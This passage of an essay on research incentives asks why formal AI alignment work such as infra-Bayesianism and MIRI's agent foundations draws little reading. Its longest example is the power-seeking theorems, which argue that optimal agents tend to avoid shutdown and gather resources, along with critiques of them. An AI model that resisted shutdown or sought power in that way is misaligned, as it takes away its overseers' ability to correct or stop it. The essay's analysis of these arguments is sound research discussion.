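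After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose it sees heads instead, and considers only the rewards it can still get. Saying "heads" gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent, although before the flip it would have had a preference. To agree with its earlier judgement, it has to multiply these rewards by one half, the probability of heads, and add the reward it expected from the tails outcome, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

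| After heads, the agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore say "tails". To work this out, it has to track two extra quantities for each environment, which are the probability left after the observation and the reward it expected in the outcomes that didn't happen. A set of ordinary probability distributions can't record either. Diffractor and Kosoy replaced the distributions with sa-measures, which record both and can include some negative values in intermediate steps. They then rebuilt much of probability theory on sets of sa-measures, including expectations, updating and a version of Bayes' theorem.

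A reader of the original posts needs to know quite a lot already:

- measure theory and functional analysis, including closed convex sets and duality theorems;
- reinforcement learning, especially what policies and environments are;
- decision theory, including problems in which the environment depends on what the agent would do in other situations;
- earlier theories of idealised reasoning, such as AIXI and logical induction.

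Readers also have to learn new vocabulary, including infradistributions, infrakernels, belief functions, and causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses. Diffractor warned readers that they faced "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other" and wouldn't get through it in one sitting, and invited them to a group read-through on a chat server.

Prerequisites make reading time vary much more between people than length does. A mathematician might need a few days for these posts, while an engineer who has never studied measure theory might need months and could reasonably give up after the introduction. So the people best placed to apply a formal result to real systems may well need the most time to read it.

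### Proofs in separate posts

Diffractor put most of the proofs in posts of their own, much as Fawcett and Higginson recommend putting equations in an appendix. Reader votes suggest where people stopped. In an April 2025 copy, LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists the introduction as a 13-minute read with 110 points and 62 comments. The two technical posts that follow it have 41 and 22 points. On a later copy of the same LessWrong page, long proof posts with estimated reading times of 31 to 46 minutes have 8 points and no comments. (The estimates can hardly allow for the time it takes to follow a proof.)

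Interest tends to fall off over any long series, and few people read proof sections for fun, so the pattern can't be attributed to the effort of reading alone. The missing comments also don't show that nobody checked the proofs, since the read-through took place elsewhere. But they are what you would expect if Chitnis and Smith were right about appendices.

Moving the proofs out of the main infra-Bayesianism posts didn't make those posts easy to read, because many of the difficult parts are definitions. Appendices work best for intermediate steps, which readers can skip without losing the argument. Readers need the definition of an sa-measure to understand the theorems about it.

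Points also don't show that voters understood the material. One reader called the series their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it."

### Distillation

One remedy is distillation, or rewriting existing research to make it easier to read. In the 2017 essay *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter argued that a researcher who saves effort by explaining an idea badly makes every reader work harder to understand it. John Wentworth's 2022 post *Call For Distillers* argued that alignment needed more people to do this work.

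Whether an explanation is worth writing depends on how many people might read it and how likely the paper is to matter. In the earlier example, 50 researchers would each expect to save 10 hours from a paper that takes 30 hours to read. If an explanation took 6 hours to read, each would expect a net saving of 4 hours, or 200 hours in total, so it would be worth writing if that took less than 200 hours, including the time the writer spent reading the original. With only ten potential readers, the limit would be 40 hours, and reading the original would take 30 of them. If the chance that the paper mattered were 2% instead of 5%, each reader would expect to save only 4 hours, so a 6-hour explanation would not be worth reading.

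Infra-Bayesianism has had many explainers. Filan made his 2021 interview to make the series more digestible, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) covered the basics again before turning to newer work. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) provided problems for people who wanted to learn the mathematics well enough to develop their own proofs. Others wrote guides, and in 2023 there was a $500 contest to explain the theory in the language of game theory.

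The introduction now recommends that newcomers start with Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, because the introduction's notation is obsolete and it wasn't written with teaching in mind. Gelb changes the order and the level of generality. She teaches basic reinforcement learning before generalising it, then works with credal sets (closed convex sets of ordinary probability distributions), and leaves the more general objects until the fifth and last part. Her proofs are still in a separate post, *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets*, which works through at least one of the original proofs in more detail.

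Some of this improvement was possible only because the research had advanced. The original theory handled certain decision problems with a "Nirvana trick", under which the agent would receive an enormous reward if it ever did something other than what the environment predicted. Since the agent assumes the worst, it can ignore environments that predict it wrongly. Diffractor later wrote that the trick had gone from a weird hack to something that follows directly from the mathematics in its most elegant form. An early distillation would have had to explain the hack. Waiting for a better version of the theory can save readers time, but it leaves them without a good explanation for years.

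Some evidence suggests that explanations attract more discussion than proofs. On LessWrong, a 2022 distillation by Thomas Larsen has 42 points and 9 comments. Gelb's 2025 introduction to credal sets has 41 points and 8 comments, while its proof section has 13 points and no comments. Both explanations drew far fewer comments than the original introduction, which has 62 but had the advantage of announcing something new.

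It is much less clear that distillation leads to follow-up research. Before the exercises came out, Diffractor reported getting little feedback on them, because giving useful feedback required working through them all. Even when research follows a successful explanation, it would be hard to tell whether the explanation caused it, since people tend to explain work that already interests them. A better test would randomly choose half of a group of similarly important formal results for distillation, then count the later papers that extend each result in the group.

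Readers can now ask a language model to explain a definition, supply missing prerequisites or expand a step in a proof. This should make formal work easier to read even when nobody has written a distillation of it. If researchers who use these tools still ignore formal results, reading difficulty will be a less convincing explanation for the low engagement.

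## Doubt about relevance: from theorem to real AI system

A reader can follow every step of a proof and still have no use for the theorem. Before it matters to someone who builds, tests or regulates AI systems, they have to accept three things:

- the assumptions describe the system well enough;
- the conclusion follows from the assumptions;
- the conclusion bears on a decision they face.

A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In the reading rule, p, the chance that a work matters to the reader, also depends on whether the assumptions fit the reader's system and whether the conclusion would change what the reader does. Suppose a safety engineer comes across an unproved claim about AI agents. She estimates a 30% chance that the assumptions fit her system, an 80% chance that the argument is valid, and a 20% chance that the conclusion, if it applied, would change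 what she does. Then p = 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8%. A flawless proof would raise p to 6%. If an experiment then raised the chance that the assumptions fit to 60%, p would double to 12%. Formal researchers may therefore put most of their effort into establishing validity, which readers doubt less than the other two factors.

Inexact assumptions can still give useful results if people know roughly how large the error is. Astronomers can treat planets as points and still predict their orbits for this reason. For most theorems about idealised agents, nobody knows how large the error is when the agent is a trained neural network.

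### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known attempt to prove something about dangerous AI behaviour concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things, such as money or survival, as means to those goals. Several writers had argued from this that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Others replied that these writers were projecting human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

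In a small example, an agent can end up in one of three permanent states: off, in room A or in room B. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, and a different reward for every state, "off" would be the best state in one out of every 1,001 arrangements.

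The general theorem covers any reward function and every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. It applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and perhaps some extra outcomes. Under some conditions on how the sets overlap, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to head for the larger set as for the smaller one. The proof pairs each shuffle that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set, by swapping the rewards on the smaller set's states with those on the matching states in the larger set.

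Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s. It is the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best total reward the agent can get from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next step's reward compared with this one's. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

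This definition of power does not imply that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the state with more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The results assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent fully observes its state, and that its policy is optimal for its reward function. They give every permutation of the rewards equal weight. The conclusion about shutdown also requires that the agent can never leave the "off" state and that it maximises average reward.

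Turner and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, and that they had not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. But they also considered designers trying to deactivate a real-world agent, and wrote that their results suggested this might not work. They conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

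Other people took the paper as support for claims about real AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) cites it among academic defences of concern about existential risk and examines it as the leading formal argument that AI systems will seek power. Turner himself once argued in a forum debate that a superintelligent agent would tend to resist shutdown even if its policy wasn't optimal.

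Turner's critic in that debate objected to studying optimal policies at all. The critic said that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would require infinite computation, and that we don't need to know what optimal StarCraft play looks like to be confident that a StarCraft program won't take over the world. Turner replied that a simplified problem is a sensible place to start, and that an agent doesn't need to be optimal to notice an advantage that people can already see.

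I think this was a reasonable reply. In a 2022 sequel, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. Their new results cover, for example, agents that settle for a good enough outcome and agents that are only more likely to choose better options. These agents are all retargetable, meaning that changing their reward function or some other parameter can redirect their behaviour.

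The equal counting of shuffles is much harder to defend, and Turner became one of its strongest critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) made two objections that apply to his own theorems. One is that a theorem about policies that maximise reward may not describe a trained network. In modern reinforcement learning, reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters, and the trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward.

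The other objection is that we can't tell which outcome training will produce by counting the possible ones. Turner borrows an example of a neural network learning four-digit addition from 992 problems out of 100 million. Almost every function that gets those 992 problems right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in practice it generalises. Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing both of his power-seeking papers, and wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. He added a note to the old debate, conceding that his critic had been right about optimal policies.

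These objections challenge the inference from the theorems to real AI systems, but they don't show that those systems are safe. Turner explicitly left out systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, which now include many of the leading models. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan towards internal goals. Researchers can test directly whether such agents resist shutdown.

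Thorstad challenges the counting in a different way, by changing how the environment represents shutdown. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under at least as many shuffles as entering either room. In the earlier example, if there were 2,000 dormant states and 1,000 rooms, dormancy would be optimal in two thirds of the shuffles.

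Perhaps designers could make agents harmless by adding sheep, in which case the danger would be easy to fix. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would treat all the dormant states as much the same. The number of states would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do, yet shutdown looked unattractive only because of that number. I find this the most damaging objection, because the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

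The choice of reward functions also matters. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it removes options. One reader objected that an optimal policy has no reason to protect the vase if the reward function ignores it. Randomly shuffled rewards will usually give an intact vase a different value from a broken one, but the rewards that people write usually won't mention the vase.

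Even if the theorem's assumptions fitted real AI systems, its conclusion might not affect many decisions. Thorstad points out that an agent with more power in the paper's sense is in a better position to get what it wants, which might be to save the whales. The argument for existential risk requires agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem doesn't supply the further premises about agents' goals needed to reach that conclusion.

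The theorem is more convincing as a reply to the charge of anthropomorphism, because it shows that avoiding shutdown can be optimal for many reward functions without any human-like survival instinct. To make that reply, the theorem only has to describe some possible agents. The theorem by Richens and colleagues that capable agents contain world models has a different advantage. It mainly assumes a level of competence, which researchers can measure in a particular agent, whereas they have no comparable way to find out which shuffles of the rewards resemble the goals that training produces.

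### Evidence that the theory will apply

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, quantified this kind of doubt about MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design". The research aimed to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Dewey gave a mature version of this theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research happened. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of.

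Dewey's main reason for doubt was that he couldn't find any case where someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its problems. The closest candidates were AIXI, an idealised agent, and Solomonoff induction, the idealised prediction method it uses. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

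Dewey also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers advocated the work, including the experts his organisation had asked to review MIRI's papers. This is weaker evidence, since he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers supported it. He attributed the philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication, but thought this explanation was less likely for AI researchers, partly because the reviewers had described the papers accurately.

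His argument about applications has held up better. He expected the theory to be least useful if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the time, and the strongest systems today are still neural networks. For a funder, a 10% chance of significantly reducing a catastrophic risk can still be well worth paying for, but an engineer trying to fix a particular system would need a much better reason to read a given paper.

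Leopold Aschenbrenner was more dismissive in 2023. He estimated there were about 300 alignment researchers and complained that many of them did "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and hacks, so he expected alignment to progress the same way. He applied this criticism to MIRI's decision theory and to the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations, though he greatly respected the Center's founder.

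The history of deep learning is good evidence about problems where a test score quickly shows that an idea has failed. Aschenbrenner thought the central difficulty of alignment was that people would be unable to judge the work of superhuman systems, and test scores are least reliable in that situation. He proposed experiments on current models that imitate the difficulty. This seems sensible, but researchers then need a reason to believe the results will carry over to superhuman systems, as they do with a theorem about ideal agents. The gap may be smaller for an experiment, but a proof that covered superhuman systems would at least not depend on people being able to check those systems' work.

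### Whether theory can wait for tests

In his essay on *Agent foundations*, Altair defends working without experiments for now. Scientists in many fields observe something and then look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks that with AI we already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what will happen. He says more observations wouldn't resolve his confusion because the answers are already in what we know.

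One critic replied in the comments that Altair was missing important information about how far real systems behave like agents at all. Humans resemble ideal agents in some ways and not in others, and language models are easy to test. The critic asked why, if a theory of agency has no implications for either, we should expect it to apply to the first really powerful AI. I think this is a good question, since those first systems will probably have a lot in common with the models just before them.

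Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory. He argued that researchers in both fields choose a subject they can't test: physics at extremely small scales in string theory, and idealised superintelligence in agent foundations. Altair answered that he was trying to explain agency in general and wanted to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked for examples of such predictions.

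A third person gave the example of his own prediction that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well from examples in their prompts, without extra training. They apparently did, though he admitted that the connection was very loose. The string theory comparison is unfair in one respect. AI systems are becoming more capable, so agent foundations should become easier to test, whereas nobody expects a particle accelerator to reach the scale of strings soon. But Altair said he had been working for more than three years without a theory ready to check, and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. Until he has one, outsiders can rely on little except his judgement.

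Much of the argument was about the history of science. Altair had compared his work to Turing's theory of computation. The critic replied that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. Another commenter pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that abstract thinking about concepts like information and computation has produced a large share of scientific progress.

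Both can be right, because the forgotten theories are evidence that p is low for a typical theory, while the famous successes show that v can be enormous. A small chance of another success like the theory of computation could justify paying some people to look for one, without giving everyone else a reason to read their drafts.

The Turing example also turned out to be less apt than Altair had thought. He had written that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter who had read a biography of Turing replied that the 1936 paper was aimed at a problem in pure mathematics and that its practical value came later. Altair welcomed the correction. The example still shows that people can find uses for a theory, but not that someone can set out to build a theory for a particular future machine and succeed.

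David Manheim gave a different defence of foundational research in 2023. He argued that it had identified many of the problems that machine learning researchers later studied, and had influenced policy discussions. He thought human oversight and regulation might keep roughly human-level AI in check for a decade or two, but that controlling much more capable systems would require deeper understanding. He also doubted that mathematicians working on foundations would be as useful doing experiments.

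Manheim's point about influence is true of ideas such as instrumental convergence, but he says that the connections may be "more conceptual than direct". People can take up a concept without reading any theorems, so this is a better argument for clear introductions than for studying proofs. The argument about later, more capable systems is stronger, because trial and error could be too dangerous with them. However, it supports a particular theory only if that theory's assumptions will fit those systems, and we know even less about them than about today's. If the mathematicians' skills don't transfer, that is a reason to fund them, but it doesn't make their results more relevant to an engineer.

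### Reasons to distrust mathematics in papers

Some readers may be wary of mathematics before they reach any particular assumption, with some reason, since an equation can make research look better without adding anything. Eriksson (2012) tested this in *The nonsense math effect* with 200 American adults who had postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, and were recruited online for $0.50 each. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the effect of a criminal record on job applications. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, with an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in its new setting.

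Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average than the one without, but the difference varied a lot by field.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
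| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The gains were statistically significant only in the last two groups. Inexperience with research can't explain them, because the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

Most alignment researchers would belong in the top row, where the equation made no clear difference. The published spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +3 points, so technical readers may penalise irrelevant mathematics slightly or not at all. The experiment used a single sentence, so it can't show how people react to 40 pages of proofs. It does suggest that authors can gain from irrelevant mathematics when their readers can't evaluate it, and readers who know this have a reason to be suspicious.

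Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in 2018 that machine learning papers often use mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify. One of their examples was the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The paper included a proof that Adam works on convex problems, which are shaped like a single valley, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Adam remained popular because it worked well in practice, so its users were evidently not relying on the theorem.

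Lipton and Steinhardt borrowed the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it in 2015 for writing in which words and symbols are only loosely connected. A reader can then slip from a formal statement to a claim about the world that the statement doesn't support. Romer warned that this could ruin the market for real theory. Telling good mathematics from mathiness takes effort, and readers who have wasted that effort too often will stop taking any paper with symbols seriously, so careful authors get no reward for their care. Under the reading rule, every disappointing paper lowers p for the next one, even an excellent one.

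The power-seeking paper has precise definitions and plain caveats, so it wasn't mathiness in the sense of trying to impress. But "power" also has an ordinary meaning, and readers can easily slip from the formal sense of keeping options open to the ordinary sense of dominating people. Turner later made a similar complaint about "reward", which sounds like something an agent must want. A less suggestive name for either quantity would probably have prevented some confusion.

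### A sound judgement or a failure to look

Low engagement could mean that people have correctly judged p to be small, or that they have never looked closely enough to know. Citation counts would be similar in both cases, but paying someone to read the work carefully would lead to different results.

When people's estimates are sound, learning more shouldn't change them in a predictable direction. One could therefore test potential users' estimates by choosing 40 formal results at random from several research programmes and asking the users how likely each is to affect their work. Experts other than the users would then study the results in depth and explain them to the users, who would report after a year which ones, if any, had changed a decision. If the users' estimates averaged 5%, about two of the 40 should matter. If eight did, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because if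 each result independently had a 5% chance of mattering, eight or more would matter less than once in a thousand trials. If none did, we would learn much less, since that would happen about 13% of the time even if the estimates were right.

Until someone runs such a test, we can judge sceptics' views partly by how they reached them. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's work before he published his doubts. Thorstad worked through the definitions in the power-seeking paper and built an environment where the argument fails. Turner had proved the paper's theorems himself. All of them could name the assumption or step they doubted. Aschenbrenner described his survey as stylised and incomplete, and argued mainly from the history of deep learning. He may well be right, but his argument would apply to almost any theory, so it is weak evidence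 about any particular result.

Careful reading can also lower p. Anyone who took the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as strong evidence about trained systems overestimated p, and would have corrected the estimate by checking which reward functions the theorem counts. A good sign that people underestimate p would be empirical researchers spending months on a problem that an existing theorem had already solved. Nobody seems to have collected such cases, though reviewers and authors probably know of some.

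## Who is rewarded for reading, reviewing and extending formal work

Someone has to read a formal result closely before anyone can know whether it matters. That reader does the work, but everyone who hears the verdict benefits. A careful review is therefore a public good, because people can use it without helping to produce it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Such goods tend to be scarce because each person would rather someone else supplied them.

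### What a careful reading costs

In a comment under a 2023 survey of the field, one alignment researcher reported having written critiques of other people's technical agendas about three times. Each took something like 100 hours, which was only enough to state the disagreement clearly, not to resolve it. An agenda is much bigger than a paper, and need not be formal, so most reviews should take less time.

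As with a distillation, whether a critique is worth this much time depends on how many people need it. If it takes 100 hours and saves each reader four, it needs 25 readers to save as much time as it took, and agent foundations is small enough that finding them is a problem. Even with enough readers, the time saved is theirs rather than the critic's.

A LessWrong user asked, in *Does anyone’s full-time job include reading and understanding all the most-promising formal...*, whether anyone has the job of keeping up with every named formal alignment research programme that made no beginner's mistakes. The user wasn't sure that any one person still understood them all. Even people inside the field could misunderstand each other's work. When Nate Soares of MIRI described John Wentworth's work, Wentworth replied that the description didn't match his current priorities.

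Nobody in the thread named such a person. One commenter asked why the question was about proofs, since the search for formal proofs of safety seemed to have failed and was probably hopeless. The user answered that proofs were just a way to separate this work from less formal agendas. A short thread is weak evidence that the job didn't exist, but it shows how quickly a question about who reads formal work turns into one about whether the work deserves reading. The annual surveys of the field come closest to doing this job, but they cover each agenda only briefly.

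### How a theorem comes to be believed

Mathematicians have the same problem on a larger scale. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that a written proof alone does not make people believe a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, who look for holes. If it survives and seems interesting, other people read it, simplify it, generalise it and use it in proofs of their own. Each use is a further test, since a false theorem will probably contradict something eventually. The three cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and said that other mathematicians ignored most of them.

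De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification, the attempt to prove that software does what its specification requires. They expected these proofs to be too long and dull for anyone to pass around, so people would never come to trust them as they trust a good theorem.

An error in a formal alignment result can survive for years if nobody rereads the proof. Other researchers found the mistake in the proof for Adam, the popular training method, but Adam had an enormous number of users. An unread proof also tends to stay in its first and clumsiest form, so it remains hard to read, and nobody discovers which assumptions are unnecessary. Cifuentes removed two assumptions from the world-model theorem only because he went back through the proof. Readers who know that nobody has reworked a proof this way have a reason to trust the result less, which makes them less likely to be the first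 to check it.

Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, solve part of this. A checked proof leaves little doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as the author encoded them, and a program can check proofs that people would find dull. This weakens the 1979 argument considerably. But the check doesn't show whether the encoded definitions match the author's description of them, or whether the theorem is useful. People also need to understand a result before they can build on it, which is partly why STOC, a leading theory conference, requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027.

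A 2015 MIRI paper on HOL, a family of proof assistants, shows what a human reader can add. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wanted a proof assistant to reason about its own proofs, as a step towards verifying software that modifies itself. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, quotes an outside expert who pointed out that they had formalised a proof system but apparently hadn't built a working checker for it inside HOL, though the proposed application seemed to need one. The expert thought non-experts could easily miss this. The omission was not an error in the proofs, so checking them by computer would not have revealed it.

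### What readers get

Voting on a forum post takes a second, and commenting takes a few minutes. Someone who spends 30 hours checking a proof also produces only a single comment, and few readers can tell how good it is. We should therefore expect votes and comments to go mostly to posts that people can judge quickly.

The lack of comments on infra-Bayesianism's long proof posts fits this explanation, though it could easily have other causes. A fair test would compare posts of similar importance that take different amounts of time to judge, and nobody seems to have done one.

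Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues say in *An Alignment Journal* that experts generally get no reward for reviewing work on forums, because academic institutions regard such reviews as informal. They give no data, but the claim is plausible. Journals also struggle to recruit reviewers. In a survey of journal editors that the Alignment Journal cites, 75% said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. Almost every field is short of reviewers, and formal alignment research has the added difficulties of long prerequisites and few qualified people.

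### What authors get

Riedel and colleagues also assert, but do not show, that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of conceptual understanding. Agent foundations papers make up a small share of the papers at those conferences, but that could be because reviewers reject most of them or because theorists rarely submit any. Comparing acceptance rates for formal and empirical alignment papers would help distinguish these explanations, and this is possible because several conferences publish their rejected submissions.

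Unfamiliar questions are a more likely obstacle than proofs alone, since these conferences accept plenty of mathematical work on learning. A computer scientist who reviewed MIRI's *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy in 2016 wrote that its authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer liked the general area but was unexcited by the particular problems, and admitted reading two or three other MIRI papers "not very carefully". Another reviewer called the paper's significance largely subjective. These two reviews are direct evidence, and they suggest a difference in taste more than a dislike of theory, but they can't establish how academics in general would react.

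Soares replied that MIRI chose such problems on purpose, because it expected to achieve more by asking questions that don't suit the established methods of computer science. He gave their awkward fit with academia as one reason for a nonprofit to work on them. This is a sensible way to find neglected problems, but few people already have a professional reason to read about them.

It is harder to tell whether laboratories prefer to hire experimenters. Few staff at safety organisations work on agent foundations, but this isn't evidence of an unfair preference, because employers who thought the theory had little value would hire the same way. Some recent hiring points against a preference for experimenters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes Sequent, an organisation whose research includes learning theory, heuristic arguments and game theory. One of the Alignment Journal's listed advisers,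 Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI. Good mathematicians can evidently get jobs in the field, but those jobs may not involve proving theorems about alignment.

People who extend someone else's programme may have the weakest incentive. They first have to learn its concepts and notation, and could spend the same months starting their own, in which they would immediately be the leading expert. This conjecture would help explain why five authors wrote nearly half of the articles in the alignment foundations cluster, but those five may also have been unusually productive.

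### When a funder commissions the reading

A funder considering a large grant has good reason to pay for careful reviews. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much to give MIRI, but found its research especially hard to evaluate. MIRI submitted five results it considered noteworthy, somewhat favoring newer staff's work at the funder's request. Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, also took part, but the funder found only one with the right background for the HOL paper. Daniel Dewey studied the agenda separately, and the advisers and grant staff then met for a day to discuss it all.

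The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though the HOL paper was an exception. Open Philanthropy described the total output as what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of its advisers didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the grant wasn't a full endorsement.

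MIRI had predicted this reaction, saying that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. If that was true, the poor reviews were very little evidence of how the research was progressing. Soares gave a specific argument for this explanation, which any theorist with bad reviews would like to believe. He agreed that neither of two papers under review was particularly compelling alone. One gave a method for respecting logical relationships between mathematical claims, and the other a method for learning from patterns in which claims turn out true. He said the interesting discovery was that these simple methods were hard to combine, and that work on combining them led to logical induction. Someone reviewing one paper at a time could easily miss this.

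No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, in 2016, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked its funder, Open Philanthropy, to keep it confidential. The following year Open Philanthropy received "a very positive review" of it from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had planned. It had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

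Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough to justify a grant. The positive review also counts somewhat against MIRI's prediction, because it suggests that a strong enough result could impress a reader from mainstream machine learning. Still, it is uncomfortable that one anonymous review could matter so much to a grant of this size. With more qualified readers, the funder wouldn't have had to rely so heavily on one.

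These reviews also benefited people who hadn't paid for them. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three completed papers, and most of its advisers let it publish anonymised versions of their own reviews. Soares called the published reviews a very valuable record of expert reactions and replied to them point by point.

### Work that authors made hard to read

Authors are responsible for some of the neglect. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wanted natural examples where the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, and gave one in his reply. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and believed this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

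In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research, keeping results internal unless its researchers had a particular reason to release them. Soares, then its executive director, said that some results might help other people build more capable AI before anyone knew how to align it. He also said that researchers might think more freely if they didn't have to keep asking which ideas were safe to share, and that writing for outsiders took time they could spend on research.

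The worry about capabilities is reasonable if the theory might help people build AI. Sceptics of MIRI's work mostly doubted that it was very relevant to real systems, and if they were right, secrecy would protect very little. But MIRI couldn't be sure in advance which ideas would be dangerous, and it is much easier to publish a result later than to take it back.

The policy's drawbacks are clearer. Nobody outside MIRI could correct, simplify or extend the unpublished work, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought this process was what made a theorem trustworthy. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the main research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Because it had published so little about them, other researchers had few details to learn from and could repeat the same mistakes.

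The policy explains only part of the low engagement with formal work. It covered one organisation, and MIRI still published some research, including *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared online that same autumn. The policy also can't explain why people didn't read results that were freely available.

### The Alignment Journal

The new Alignment Journal aims to pay people for careful reading and give them credit for it. Its founders believe that conferences rush their reviewers, journals are slow, and forums provide no certificate that outsiders recognise. One of the journal's acceptance criteria is that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It isn't enough that somebody might find it useful someday.

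The Alignment Journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, or $20 an hour if it took 30 hours. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500, or $50 an hour for the same 30 hours.

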